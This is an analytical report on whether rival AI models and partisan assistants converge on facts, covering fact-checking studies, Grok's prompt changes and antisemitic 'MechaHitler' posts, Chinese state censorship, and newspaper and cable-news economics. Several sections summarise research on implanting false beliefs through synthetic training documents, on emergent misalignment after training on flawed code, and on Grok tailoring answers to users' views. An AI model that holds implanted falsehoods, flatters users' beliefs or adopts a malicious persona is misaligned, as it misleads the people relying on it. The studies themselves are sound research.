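| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

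A "false" verdict on a true headline reduced trust about as much as a correct "true" verdict raised it. A "true" verdict on a false headline had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants could already recognize some false headlines.

The widest gap in accuracy on true headlines was between 91 percent for the left bot and 80 percent for the right one. If every miss was a verdict of "false", the changes in the second experiment imply that the left bot would raise trust in true headlines by about 0.90 points on average and the right bot by about 0.67. Users of either bot would end up better informed than before, with a fairly small gap between the two groups.

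The bot's politics had little effect on whether people believed it. In the first experiment, though, a true headline that favoured the other side gained less trust if the participant saw the bot as politically distant. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. The small overall effect seems to conflict with the survey in which naming Grok divided the parties, but Grok is a famous product with a famous owner, and these bots had no brand or history.

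Politics had much more influence on which bot people chose. In the second experiment, 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left bot, while 64.2 percent of conservatives and about a quarter of moderates chose the right one. More than a third of conservatives preferred a bot that drew on outlets like the Guardian and MSNBC. If commercial users behaved the same way, the audience of a right-wing assistant would be less isolated from the other side than its marketing might suggest.

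However, the experiment's design made agreement more likely. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and both bots were told to cite such sites where possible, so they could often look up the answer. He and colleagues say this instruction helped the bots reach correct verdicts. A company selling a partisan assistant could exclude fact-checkers from its sources and tell the model to distrust them. So the result mainly shows that partisan news sources and a partisan persona do not push verdicts far apart when both assistants can still read the same fact-checks.

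### Comparisons across more models

Other tests suggest that access to the same documents matters a lot. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had given, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. If all six labels were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17.

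Without help, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on fact-checking, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search improved the scores of OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers supplied relevant summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

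The low scores exaggerate the disagreement on substance, because confusing two neighbouring labels counts as much as calling a true claim false. The high score is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that has read a summary of PolitiFact's article has probably read the reason for the rating. But an assistant gets the same help when it searches the web and finds a fact-check.

Claims too new to have a published fact-check are a harder test. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models about claims just before it published its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many about fake or mislabelled images, but did not report how many answers were correct. The chatbots often changed their answers once the articles were online. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all first said that a fake picture of a damaged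 Ryanair window was real, but later gave the correct answer.

Full Fact used the companies' developer interfaces, and both OpenAI and Google objected that the results do not represent what ordinary users see. Google said that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, the site "consistently debunked" them.

Chatbots mostly recognized well-known falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that when National Public Radio and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them. The AI summaries above search results did worse. In a much smaller test, *Althea* (2026) gave several tools ten claims that human fact-checkers had already examined. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, judged all ten correctly, Google's AI Mode missed one and Perplexity missed two.

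A clearer split appears when a model's home government has a strong interest in the answer. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. Only DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on whether China was committing human rights violations in Xinjiang, and it did so in all three wordings of the question. The other eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini, took the opposite side. The question calls for some judgement, but much of it depends on checkable events, such as mass detentions. Competition among American companies creates no comparable pressure to deny particular events, although a determined owner could apply it.

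Most of the other questions in that study were about which side was justified, so they measured opinions. Grok's opinions seem to differ from those of its rivals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the other models', while Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each averaged above 0.80. The comparisons of verdicts do not yet show whether Grok also differs on facts, because the large comparisons pair it only with Perplexity.

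### Agreement does not guarantee accuracy

Agreement between two assistants is good evidence that they are right if they make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they make the same ones. For two assistants that are each right on 80 percent of true-or-false claims, the table shows how the strength of this evidence changes as their errors overlap more.

| Claims that both get wrong | Claims they agree on | Chance that a shared verdict is right |
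|---|---|---|
| 4% (unrelated errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 10% | 80% | 88% |
| 15% | 90% | 83% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

The assistants are equally accurate in every row. The more they agree, the less a user gains by asking the second one.

Research on other subjects has found a large overlap in models' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two public collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in one collection and 60 percent in the other, at least about twice the baseline. More accurate models had more errors in common. Agreement between two assistants may therefore not become more informative as models improve, even if both assistants become more reliable.

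In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters.

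None of these studies tested political claims, but Full Fact's list of errors shows a similar pattern. It includes 33 claims on which at least one model was wrong before the fact-check came out. Only one company's models were wrong on 18 of them. Models from at least two companies were wrong on the other 15, and on 12 of those, at least two companies' models made the same mistake. Most of those mistakes came from accepting a fake or mislabelled image, so there was often only one obvious way to be wrong. Still, someone who checked Grok's answer against Gemini's or ChatGPT's would often have received false confirmation.

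Another check is to compare assistants' verdicts with Community Notes, which are written by volunteers on X and appear under a post only after people with different political views have rated them as helpful. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, cites a finding by Renault and colleagues that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts with a "misleading" verdict. Not all of these cases are factual disagreements. Wack and Warren examined 171 notes that appeared under posts Grok had judged true, and found that 57 percent disputed the post's main claim, while 37 percent objected to something else, such as the framing or missing context.

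### The conservative argument that assistants share one bias

Some conservative critics say the main assistants agree because they share a left-wing bias. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, argues that chatbots rely too heavily on left-wing media. If so, agreement among ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would be little evidence that their answers are correct.

Fox News gives an example from the 2026 Senate race in Maine. When asked for the latest major developments involving the Democratic candidate Graham Platner, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude gave answers with little or no mention of Fox's new report on offensive posts he had written on Reddit. Gemini and ChatGPT led with his progress in the race. According to the Media Research Center, Grok did credit the report. Google replied that it designs Gemini to give neutral answers. The case shows three rival chatbots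 leaving out much the same information, though it concerns emphasis more than verdicts, since Fox does not accuse them of denying the posts.

The group also reports that in January ChatGPT denied that Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist killed in September 2025, had been assassinated. That is a factual error, but a model of any political leaning would make it if its training text was collected before his death and it answered without searching the web.

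Issues & Insights (2026), a conservative opinion site, lists academic studies that found a left-wing lean in leading models. These include a 2023 Brookings study of ChatGPT's answers on political and social issues and the Stanford and Dartmouth study in which Americans judged models' answers. The studies are good evidence that models lean left in their opinions, but not that they give false verdicts on checkable claims.

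The best evidence for the critics comes from the sources that assistants use. DeVerna and colleagues found that the outlets cited by models with web search leaned left overall, even excluding PolitiFact. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that even Grok depends on mainstream sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. A false story that these sources repeated could therefore reach users of every major assistant. However, NewsGuard rated nearly 99 percent of the sources in DeVerna and colleagues' study as generally credible, and the researchers could not tell whether the lean came from the models, the search tools or the supply of news.

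The critics can also question how researchers measure accuracy. Nearly all the tests described here use professional fact-checkers or mainstream news agencies as the standard. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 62 percent of the true headlines came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and the rest came from fact-checkers' articles. If fact-checkers and assistants were biased in the same direction, their agreement would count as accuracy. This may be why both bots' harsher ratings of Republican posts don't persuade doubters. The bots could be biased, or those posts could have contained more errors. Earlier studies that used ordinary people's judgements instead of professionals' found the same difference between the parties, which supports the second explanation.

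Two other findings are hard to explain by a single shared bias. Grok and Perplexity agreed with each other on 52.6 percent of posts, slightly less often than either agreed with human fact-checkers. The samples differ, but if the two assistants shared a strong bias that the fact-checkers lacked, they should agree with each other more than with the fact-checkers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the right-leaning bot drew its news from conservative outlets and still reached the standard verdict on at least 80 percent of true headlines, though it also had access to fact-checkers, which makes this weaker evidence.

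The direction of the errors is more informative, because a shared left-wing bias should produce errors that mostly help the left. Full Fact's list contains errors that would please each side. Grok wrongly accepted as real an AI-generated image of a rally against Reform UK, a right-wing party, and an AI-generated video of migrants crossing the English Channel in a small boat. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash both said that fake videos of Muslim crowds praying in London's streets were real. Full Fact did not compile the list to test for bias, and a few examples cannot rule it out. In the Forum AI test, only Grok's biased answers leaned mostly right, which is consistent with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sharing a left-wing bias, but not with every major assistant sharing one.

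## Whether a developer can slant a model's facts without damaging it

The commercial case for convergence depends on whether a developer can slant a model on politics without making it worse at the work companies pay for. The developer can slant it by rewriting the system prompt, limiting its sources, or changing its post-training or the text it learns from. Changing the training text alters what the model has learned and takes far more work than rewriting the prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged.

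### Grok's instructions in July 2025

The best-documented attempts to slant a model through its prompt come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In May 2025 an employee, acting alone, added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI stopped it. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI itself added instructions to treat media viewpoints as biased and, according to PolitiFact, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

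On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI temporarily disabled the bot, apologized and withdrew the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update had restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines had caused the posts. In its account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, it blamed three of them. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, the line about tone made Grok continue in the vein of whatever hate speech was already in the thread.

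If xAI is right, Grok did much of the damage by imitating hostile users, and only one of the three lines concerned politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* instead links the posts to the permission to be "politically incorrect". But xAI restored a prompt with that permission on 15 July, so it evidently didn't think the wording was too dangerous to use. On either account, a short instruction about attitude changed far more of Grok's behavior than xAI wanted.

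The New York Times tested how changes to Grok's system prompt affected its answers to ordinary political questions. It put 41 questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over the preceding months. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt because it lacked "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

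Researchers can count violent incidents, so a prompt did change a verdict on a factual question. That verdict is open to argument, though, because "more violent" can mean more attacks or more deaths, and several studies have found right-wing attacks to be deadlier. Grok's answer on the number of genders also changed, from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to two on 11 July, but the answer depends heavily on what the speaker means by gender.

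xAI also sells businesses a version called "Unprompted Grok", which runs without these instructions. It answered the same questions much more neutrally, about as ChatGPT and Gemini did. So in July 2025 xAI was already offering a slanted assistant to the public and a fairly neutral one to companies, which is the arrangement that Vox doubted would work in practice. The public version embarrassed xAI badly, but its instructions did not alter the model that businesses were using.

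A slant that comes from a prompt also disappears when the developer removes the prompt, and sometimes sooner. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well a prompt can make a model accept a false claim. They had Claude write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and gave the most effective one to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Llama then applied the false claim even in tasks that only touched on it. But it often dropped the claim when a second model disputed it or when the researchers told Llama to examine its answer critically. A user who argued back could probably get the model to drop the claim too.

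A prompt works well for producing one-sided arguments. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which voters discussed a policy with a chatbot. A chatbot prompted to argue for one side moved their attitudes by over 10 percentage points more than an unsteered chatbot did.

### How far Grok has moved since

Later tests of Grok gave mixed results. When Brookings tested it in autumn 2025, Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass, a 62-question quiz, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. In March 2026, Musk and X were promoting a new version, Grok 4.20, as less politically correct than its rivals (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). When the Washington Post tested Grok 4.3 three months later,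 slightly more of its one-sided answers still leaned left than right.

A model's average score can change little even when its answers to some users change a lot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* scored answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With refusals counted as 5, Grok's average moved only from 5.10 in February 2026 to 4.72 in July. But when Grok took a position, its answers to strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to between 3.9 and 4.7.

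The same audit tested a more factual topic, climate change, by scoring answers on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 when given no information about the user, but 6.78 when the user had just expressed strong doubts about climate change. Most of its answers to sceptics said that humans cause climate change but played down how serious it is, while about a quarter called the warming mostly natural. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral all averaged above 9.8 with the same sceptical users.

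Grok's departure from the consensus was not very firm. Each time the user pressed for a direct answer, without arguing for either side, Grok moved back toward the consensus by an average of 0.85 points. Hausfather's impression from 2025 that Grok was surprisingly consistent on climate may therefore hold mainly for people who ask without pressing. The audit could not show whether xAI had intended any of this.

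Uneven opinions don't prove tampering either. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that a moderate overall score often hides extreme answers, with a model standing to the left of committed Democrats on some issues and to the right of committed Republicans on others. So Grok's right-leaning answers on trans rights, which The Decoder took as a sign of deliberate intervention, could have arisen without it.

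### Limiting the sources

Truth Search leaned left on both Brookings quizzes despite its conservative sources, which shows that restricting a model's sources does little to change its general outlook. When asked whether public money should support independent broadcasters, it cited articles about Donald Trump at the United Nations, the House committee on the January 6 attack, and the Chinese Communist Party.

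Quiz questions like these are a weak test of how much sources can affect an assistant's answers. A model's training data includes thousands of arguments about public broadcasting, so it can answer without reading anything new. Its training doesn't cover what happened yesterday. If none of the permitted outlets reports a story, the assistant may not be able to tell the user that it happened, and if they all report it wrongly, the assistant has no other information to correct them with.

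The choice of sources therefore matters most for recent events. It takes effect at once, and the developer can reverse it just as quickly without retraining the model. The damage is mostly limited to searches, where a narrow list of outlets produces irrelevant citations and gaps on subjects those outlets seldom cover. The right-leaning bot in the experiment by He, Horne and Nevo stayed fairly accurate, but it could also search fact-checking sites.

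### Training on bad answers

Post-training changes the model itself, so a slant acquired there remains when someone removes the prompt, but the training can also change other behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security flaws, and the models also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

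In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the broader effect disappeared. The model still learned to write the bad code, but the examples had an innocent explanation, which may be why the effect shrank.

One theory is that a model learns from its training examples what kind of author would write them. Code that secretly endangers its user suggests a malicious author, and the model takes on that character everywhere. A rival theory is that the changes that teach the model the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

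*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the two theories on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a type of character and was present before the harmful training. Blocking this pattern throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Removing the pattern from the training updates, instead of from the model's activity, made almost no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the by-product theory.

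If the theory about authors is right, the side effects of political training depend on how the false answers read. Answers that read like a liar's work could make the model less honest in general, while those that read like sincere conservative or progressive writing might only teach it other opinions that such writers tend to hold. This is a guess from experiments on flawed code and bad advice, not political training.

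Training a model on bad advice can make it less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on MASK from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. MASK tests whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when given a reason to lie. The model could still answer honestly after this training. When the experimenters pushed its internal activity toward honesty, its score rose to 79.4 percent, higher than before the training.

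Researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment in many kinds and sizes of model, but the exact rates are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that they change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how badly the retrained model would answer a question from the original model's internal activity on that question. A careful developer might therefore be able to find and repair the worst-affected areas before release.

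### What retraining did to Arya

Gab's Arya is the closest commercial example. In the Brookings tests, it gave conservative answers to nearly every question but contradicted itself on 42.5 percent of them, sometimes answering the same question three different ways in separate chats.

The contradictions were about opinions, so they are not factual errors. Arya's tendency to scramble the answer options is more worrying, because copying a listed phrase is a very basic task. Gab's training may have caused this, or Gab may have started from a weak model. Brookings gives no comparable rate of contradiction for the other six assistants, so it is hard to say how unusual Arya was.

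The conservative slant may not have lasted, since Arya gave almost no purely right-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test of June 2026. This may be because the test was different, or because Gab had moved Arya to a newer underlying model. A company that adapts other developers' models has to repeat its political training each time it switches to a newer one, and if it doesn't switch, its product falls behind its rivals in ability.

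### Putting false facts into the training text

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant false claims by training. For each claim, they had a language model write many varied documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They put a marker at the start of each document, mixed 40,000 of the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. Without the markers and web pages, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions.

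They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds, usually one at a time:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| An event before it ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| A technical claim that sounds plausible | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
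| A claim that contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The plausible claims held up very well. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. Models usually stuck to their false claims even after the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false, and they usually did so through four rounds of argument with another model. They often argued back by citing details from the invented documents. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason did not consistently help it find the error.

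Models were less consistent in treating absurd claims as true. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could recognize the law as wrong when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. These caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it.

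The method worked better on larger models, so the more capable assistants of late 2026 are not obviously safer from it. But an isolated claim about golf is much easier to implant than a political account of the past ten years. Slocum and colleagues say they did not test large, connected sets of beliefs. An assistant that searches the web would also keep finding pages that contradict what it learned in training.

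A developer could also slant the text that describes people and events without inventing any facts. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok, is a possible source of such text. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies with Wikipedia's, estimating from each sentence how likely its writer was to support conservatives or liberals. On the resulting scale from −1 to +1, 89 percent of 572 Republicans' biographies were further right in Grokipedia, by an average of 0.126. Only about half of the Democrats' biographies were further right.

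Across the 98,013 biographies that appear in both encyclopedias, the average shift was 0.002. A model trained on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia would get friendlier accounts of Republican politicians, but the biographies of nearly everyone else would differ little politically. The measure captures tone rather than accuracy, so the shift could occur without any false statements. Any developer can also collect Grokipedia from the open web. If several did, rival assistants would pick up the slant too and agree with Grok more.

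### Models built under state censorship

Chinese developers have gone furthest in making capable models depart from the factual record on chosen subjects. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI in China must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 3 percent.

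False answers were less common than refusals. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about 8 percent of the time, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 percent. Only DeepSeek, at about 22 percent, was far above that range. Some answers left out the main point, such as one about internet censorship that never mentioned the Great Firewall. Others were made up, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

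Chinese training text already omits much of this history, but that may not fully explain the gap. The Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the difference between the two groups was much smaller on less sensitive political topics. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove the rules caused the difference.

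Newer models show the same pattern. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models complied with requests to produce political content. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims, but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a compliance rate 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for harmless ones, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China. Ten of the 19 models showed a drop of less than 10 points.

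The US standards agency, NIST, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST is part of a government that competes with China, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its finding.

This censorship has done little visible harm to the models' other abilities. NIST tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, with these results:

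| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek was well behind in computer security, but it is hard to see how censoring answers about Tiananmen Square would cause that. In science and mathematics it was close to the American models or level with them. Those scores rule out a large general loss of ability in those subjects, though they don't show how DeepSeek would have scored without censorship. A company that buys the model for engineering calculations would have little reason to notice its answers about Xinjiang.

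A censored model usually still contains the correct information. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 90 questions about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 tended to answer badly, so the results don't show how often it is wrong in general. The models often stated falsehoods but sometimes gave the true answer to the same question. When asked to judge their own answers, the models spotted the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

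Simple techniques brought out more of the truth, such as showing the model 16 truthful answers on other subjects before asking the question, or dropping the usual chat format and having the model continue a text in which an unbiased AI was about to speak. The best techniques also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every falsehood. This is closer to what Slocum and colleagues found for prompts than for implanted facts. The developers seem to have trained the models to withhold or deny what they learned in pretraining, without replacing it.

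Censorship of this kind also affects requests beyond its targets. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests that could help people organize, even when the activity was lawful and supported the government. In a separate test, three of the models correctly identified 95.2 percent of mild political criticism as unrelated to organizing, but their refusals did not follow that distinction closely.

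American models have some of the same limits. Fortune (2026) describes a report by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In tests of ten commercial models, run from Australia, the Board found that American models sometimes applied the speech laws of countries such as China and Thailand to users elsewhere.

### Which facts are cheap to move

A false claim is hard to maintain when it conflicts with many other things the model has learned. Suppose a developer wanted its assistant to say that American prices rose by 35 percent during Joe Biden's term instead of 21 percent. The consumer price index was 261.6 when he took office and 317.7 when he left. A 35 percent rise would have taken it to about 353. Any user could ask for the two index values and calculate the increase, so the developer would also have to change the later value, the monthly figures leading up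 to it, and much of what the model says about wages and pensions.

What one politician said in a private meeting has few such connections, so a false account of it, like the false story about the golfer, could survive a good deal of questioning. Events from the past few weeks are even easier to misrepresent, because the developer needs to control only the documents that the assistant retrieves. The easiest method is to choose which true facts to mention and in what tone, which contradicts nothing.

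A developer can also slant a model's claims about hidden causes with little damage to the model, even when the events are well documented. An assistant that said fraud decided the 2020 election could leave most of the record in place and add that the courts and election officials were wrong, whereas one that said Donald Trump was president in 2022 would have to contradict almost everything else on record about that year. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a similar way, using documents that supplied background to make each claim seem reasonable.

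The Chinese models show that a developer can also suppress facts that are hard to alter, such as a massacre with thousands of witnesses, and still build a model that excels at mathematics. But the model often refuses to answer, so users can tell that something is missing, and it sometimes reveals the truth anyway. Chinese developers accept these defects because the law leaves them little choice, and China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. An American company's model would have the same defects, but its users could ask a rival model instead, and the list of subjects to suppress would change with the news.

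## Whether customers reward accuracy or agreement with their views

A slanted assistant loses customers to its rivals only if those customers want accuracy enough to switch. They may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Partisan assistants are too new and have too few users for us to tell which matters more to customers, but American newspapers and cable channels have sold slanted news for decades, and economists have studied which news their customers chose.

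### Newspapers follow their readers

After developing the reputation model, Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether the slant of newspapers comes from their readers or their owners. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), they first looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted such phrases in the news coverage of 429 daily newspapers and scored each paper by which party its language resembled.

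Within a single metropolitan area, newspapers that sounded more Republican sold relatively better in zip codes where more political donors gave to Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro used this pattern to estimate the most profitable slant for each newspaper, and the average newspaper's actual slant was very close to it. Moving one standard deviation away would cost a newspaper about 18 percent of its variable profit, though the margin of error is wide.

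Readers' politics explained about 20 percent of the differences in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity explained about 4 percent, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro attributed about 63 percent of the variation in their measure to error, so readers' politics would account for roughly half of the real differences.

Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether the papers had instead shaped their readers' politics. They predicted each area's politics from its church attendance between 1972 and 1998, which newspapers are unlikely to have influenced, and got nearly the same result. They also doubt that journalists' own views matter much. Reporters' and editors' salaries come to roughly 10 percent of variable profit, so a paper would do better by ignoring its readers only if staff willing to write what readers want cost almost three times as much. An AI company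 whose engineers lean left would have a similar reason to overrule them, but only if its customers cared as much about slant as newspaper readers did.

"Death tax" and "estate tax" are names for the same tax, so a newspaper could score at either end of the index without printing anything false. The study is therefore good evidence that customers reward language that fits their politics, but weak evidence that they reward false claims. Gentzkow and Shapiro also treat each newspaper as a local monopoly. A newspaper in a Republican town can cater to that town's views, but a general assistant serves the whole country and can cater to local tastes only by adapting to each user.

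### Fox News went further than its viewers wanted

Cable news channels compete for the same national audience. Their influence is hard to measure because people who watch Fox News mostly leaned right already. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, addressed this problem by using channel numbers. People watch a channel more at position 25 than at position 65, and Fox's position in a given town depended largely on when the local cable company upgraded its equipment and negotiated with new channels. Fox's position did not predict how the area had voted in 1996, or how much Fox the area's satellite subscribers watched on their separate national line-up.

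A typical difference in channel position added 2.5 minutes of Fox viewing a week, which raised the Republican presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people who watched more because of it. The same test for MSNBC, Fox's left-leaning rival, found no clear effect.

Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which viewers prefer channels close to their own politics and drift toward the politics of what they watch. Over ten simulated years, 10,000 viewers became 2.5 percent more polarized on a standard measure, about as much as the American public did in a decade. When the researchers removed the preference for like-minded news, viewers sampled all the channels and fewer ended up at the extremes. In the model, slanted channels polarized the public only when viewers also preferred news they agreed with.

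Yet Fox was further to the right than its potential audience wanted. In the model, a more centrist Fox would have gained 5 minutes of viewing per person per week in 2000 and 35 minutes in 2008, when people watched it for about 60 minutes a week. Martin and Yurukoglu warn against assuming that the owner gave up these viewers to help Republicans. Fox News got 64 percent of its revenue in 2015 from fees that cable and satellite companies paid to carry it, and those companies probably pay more for a channel unlike the others. This resembles the model in which newspapers exaggerate their differences to keep prices up, but a company offering a free assistant has no such fee to protect.

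### Fox viewers who watched CNN went back to Fox

For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and hardly any CNN. About 800 people took part, 92 percent of them Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). In the autumn of 2020, the researchers paid more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks. Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* reports that these viewers had to pass quizzes on the programmes and got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average, so most of them were watching.

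The two channels covered different news. CNN focused on Covid and the integrity of the election, while Fox focused on race and protests. Fox covered the agreements between Israel and several Arab states, a success for Trump, about fifteen times as much as CNN did. Broockman and Kalla call this kind of slant through emphasis "partisan coverage filtering".

Switching from Fox changed what viewers believed. Those who switched were 10 points less likely than those who stayed to believe that Biden's supporters were happy about shootings of police officers, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police if Biden won. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", but their votes and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing did not change.

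The paid viewers also became 0.20 standard deviations more doubtful that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. In the reputation model, a source that loses trust in this way loses customers. But CJR reports that the viewers returned to Fox once the payments stopped. Kalla attributed this to people wanting to watch "the side that makes them feel good".

Habit may also play a part. In a separate study of viewing records, *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue that a channel's non-political attractions lead people to watch it even when they don't fully share its slant. The viewers in the experiment had learned that Fox left things out, but they had not come to think better of CNN or found a source they liked more. A person who chooses an assistant because it is good with spreadsheets could likewise put up with its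 politics.

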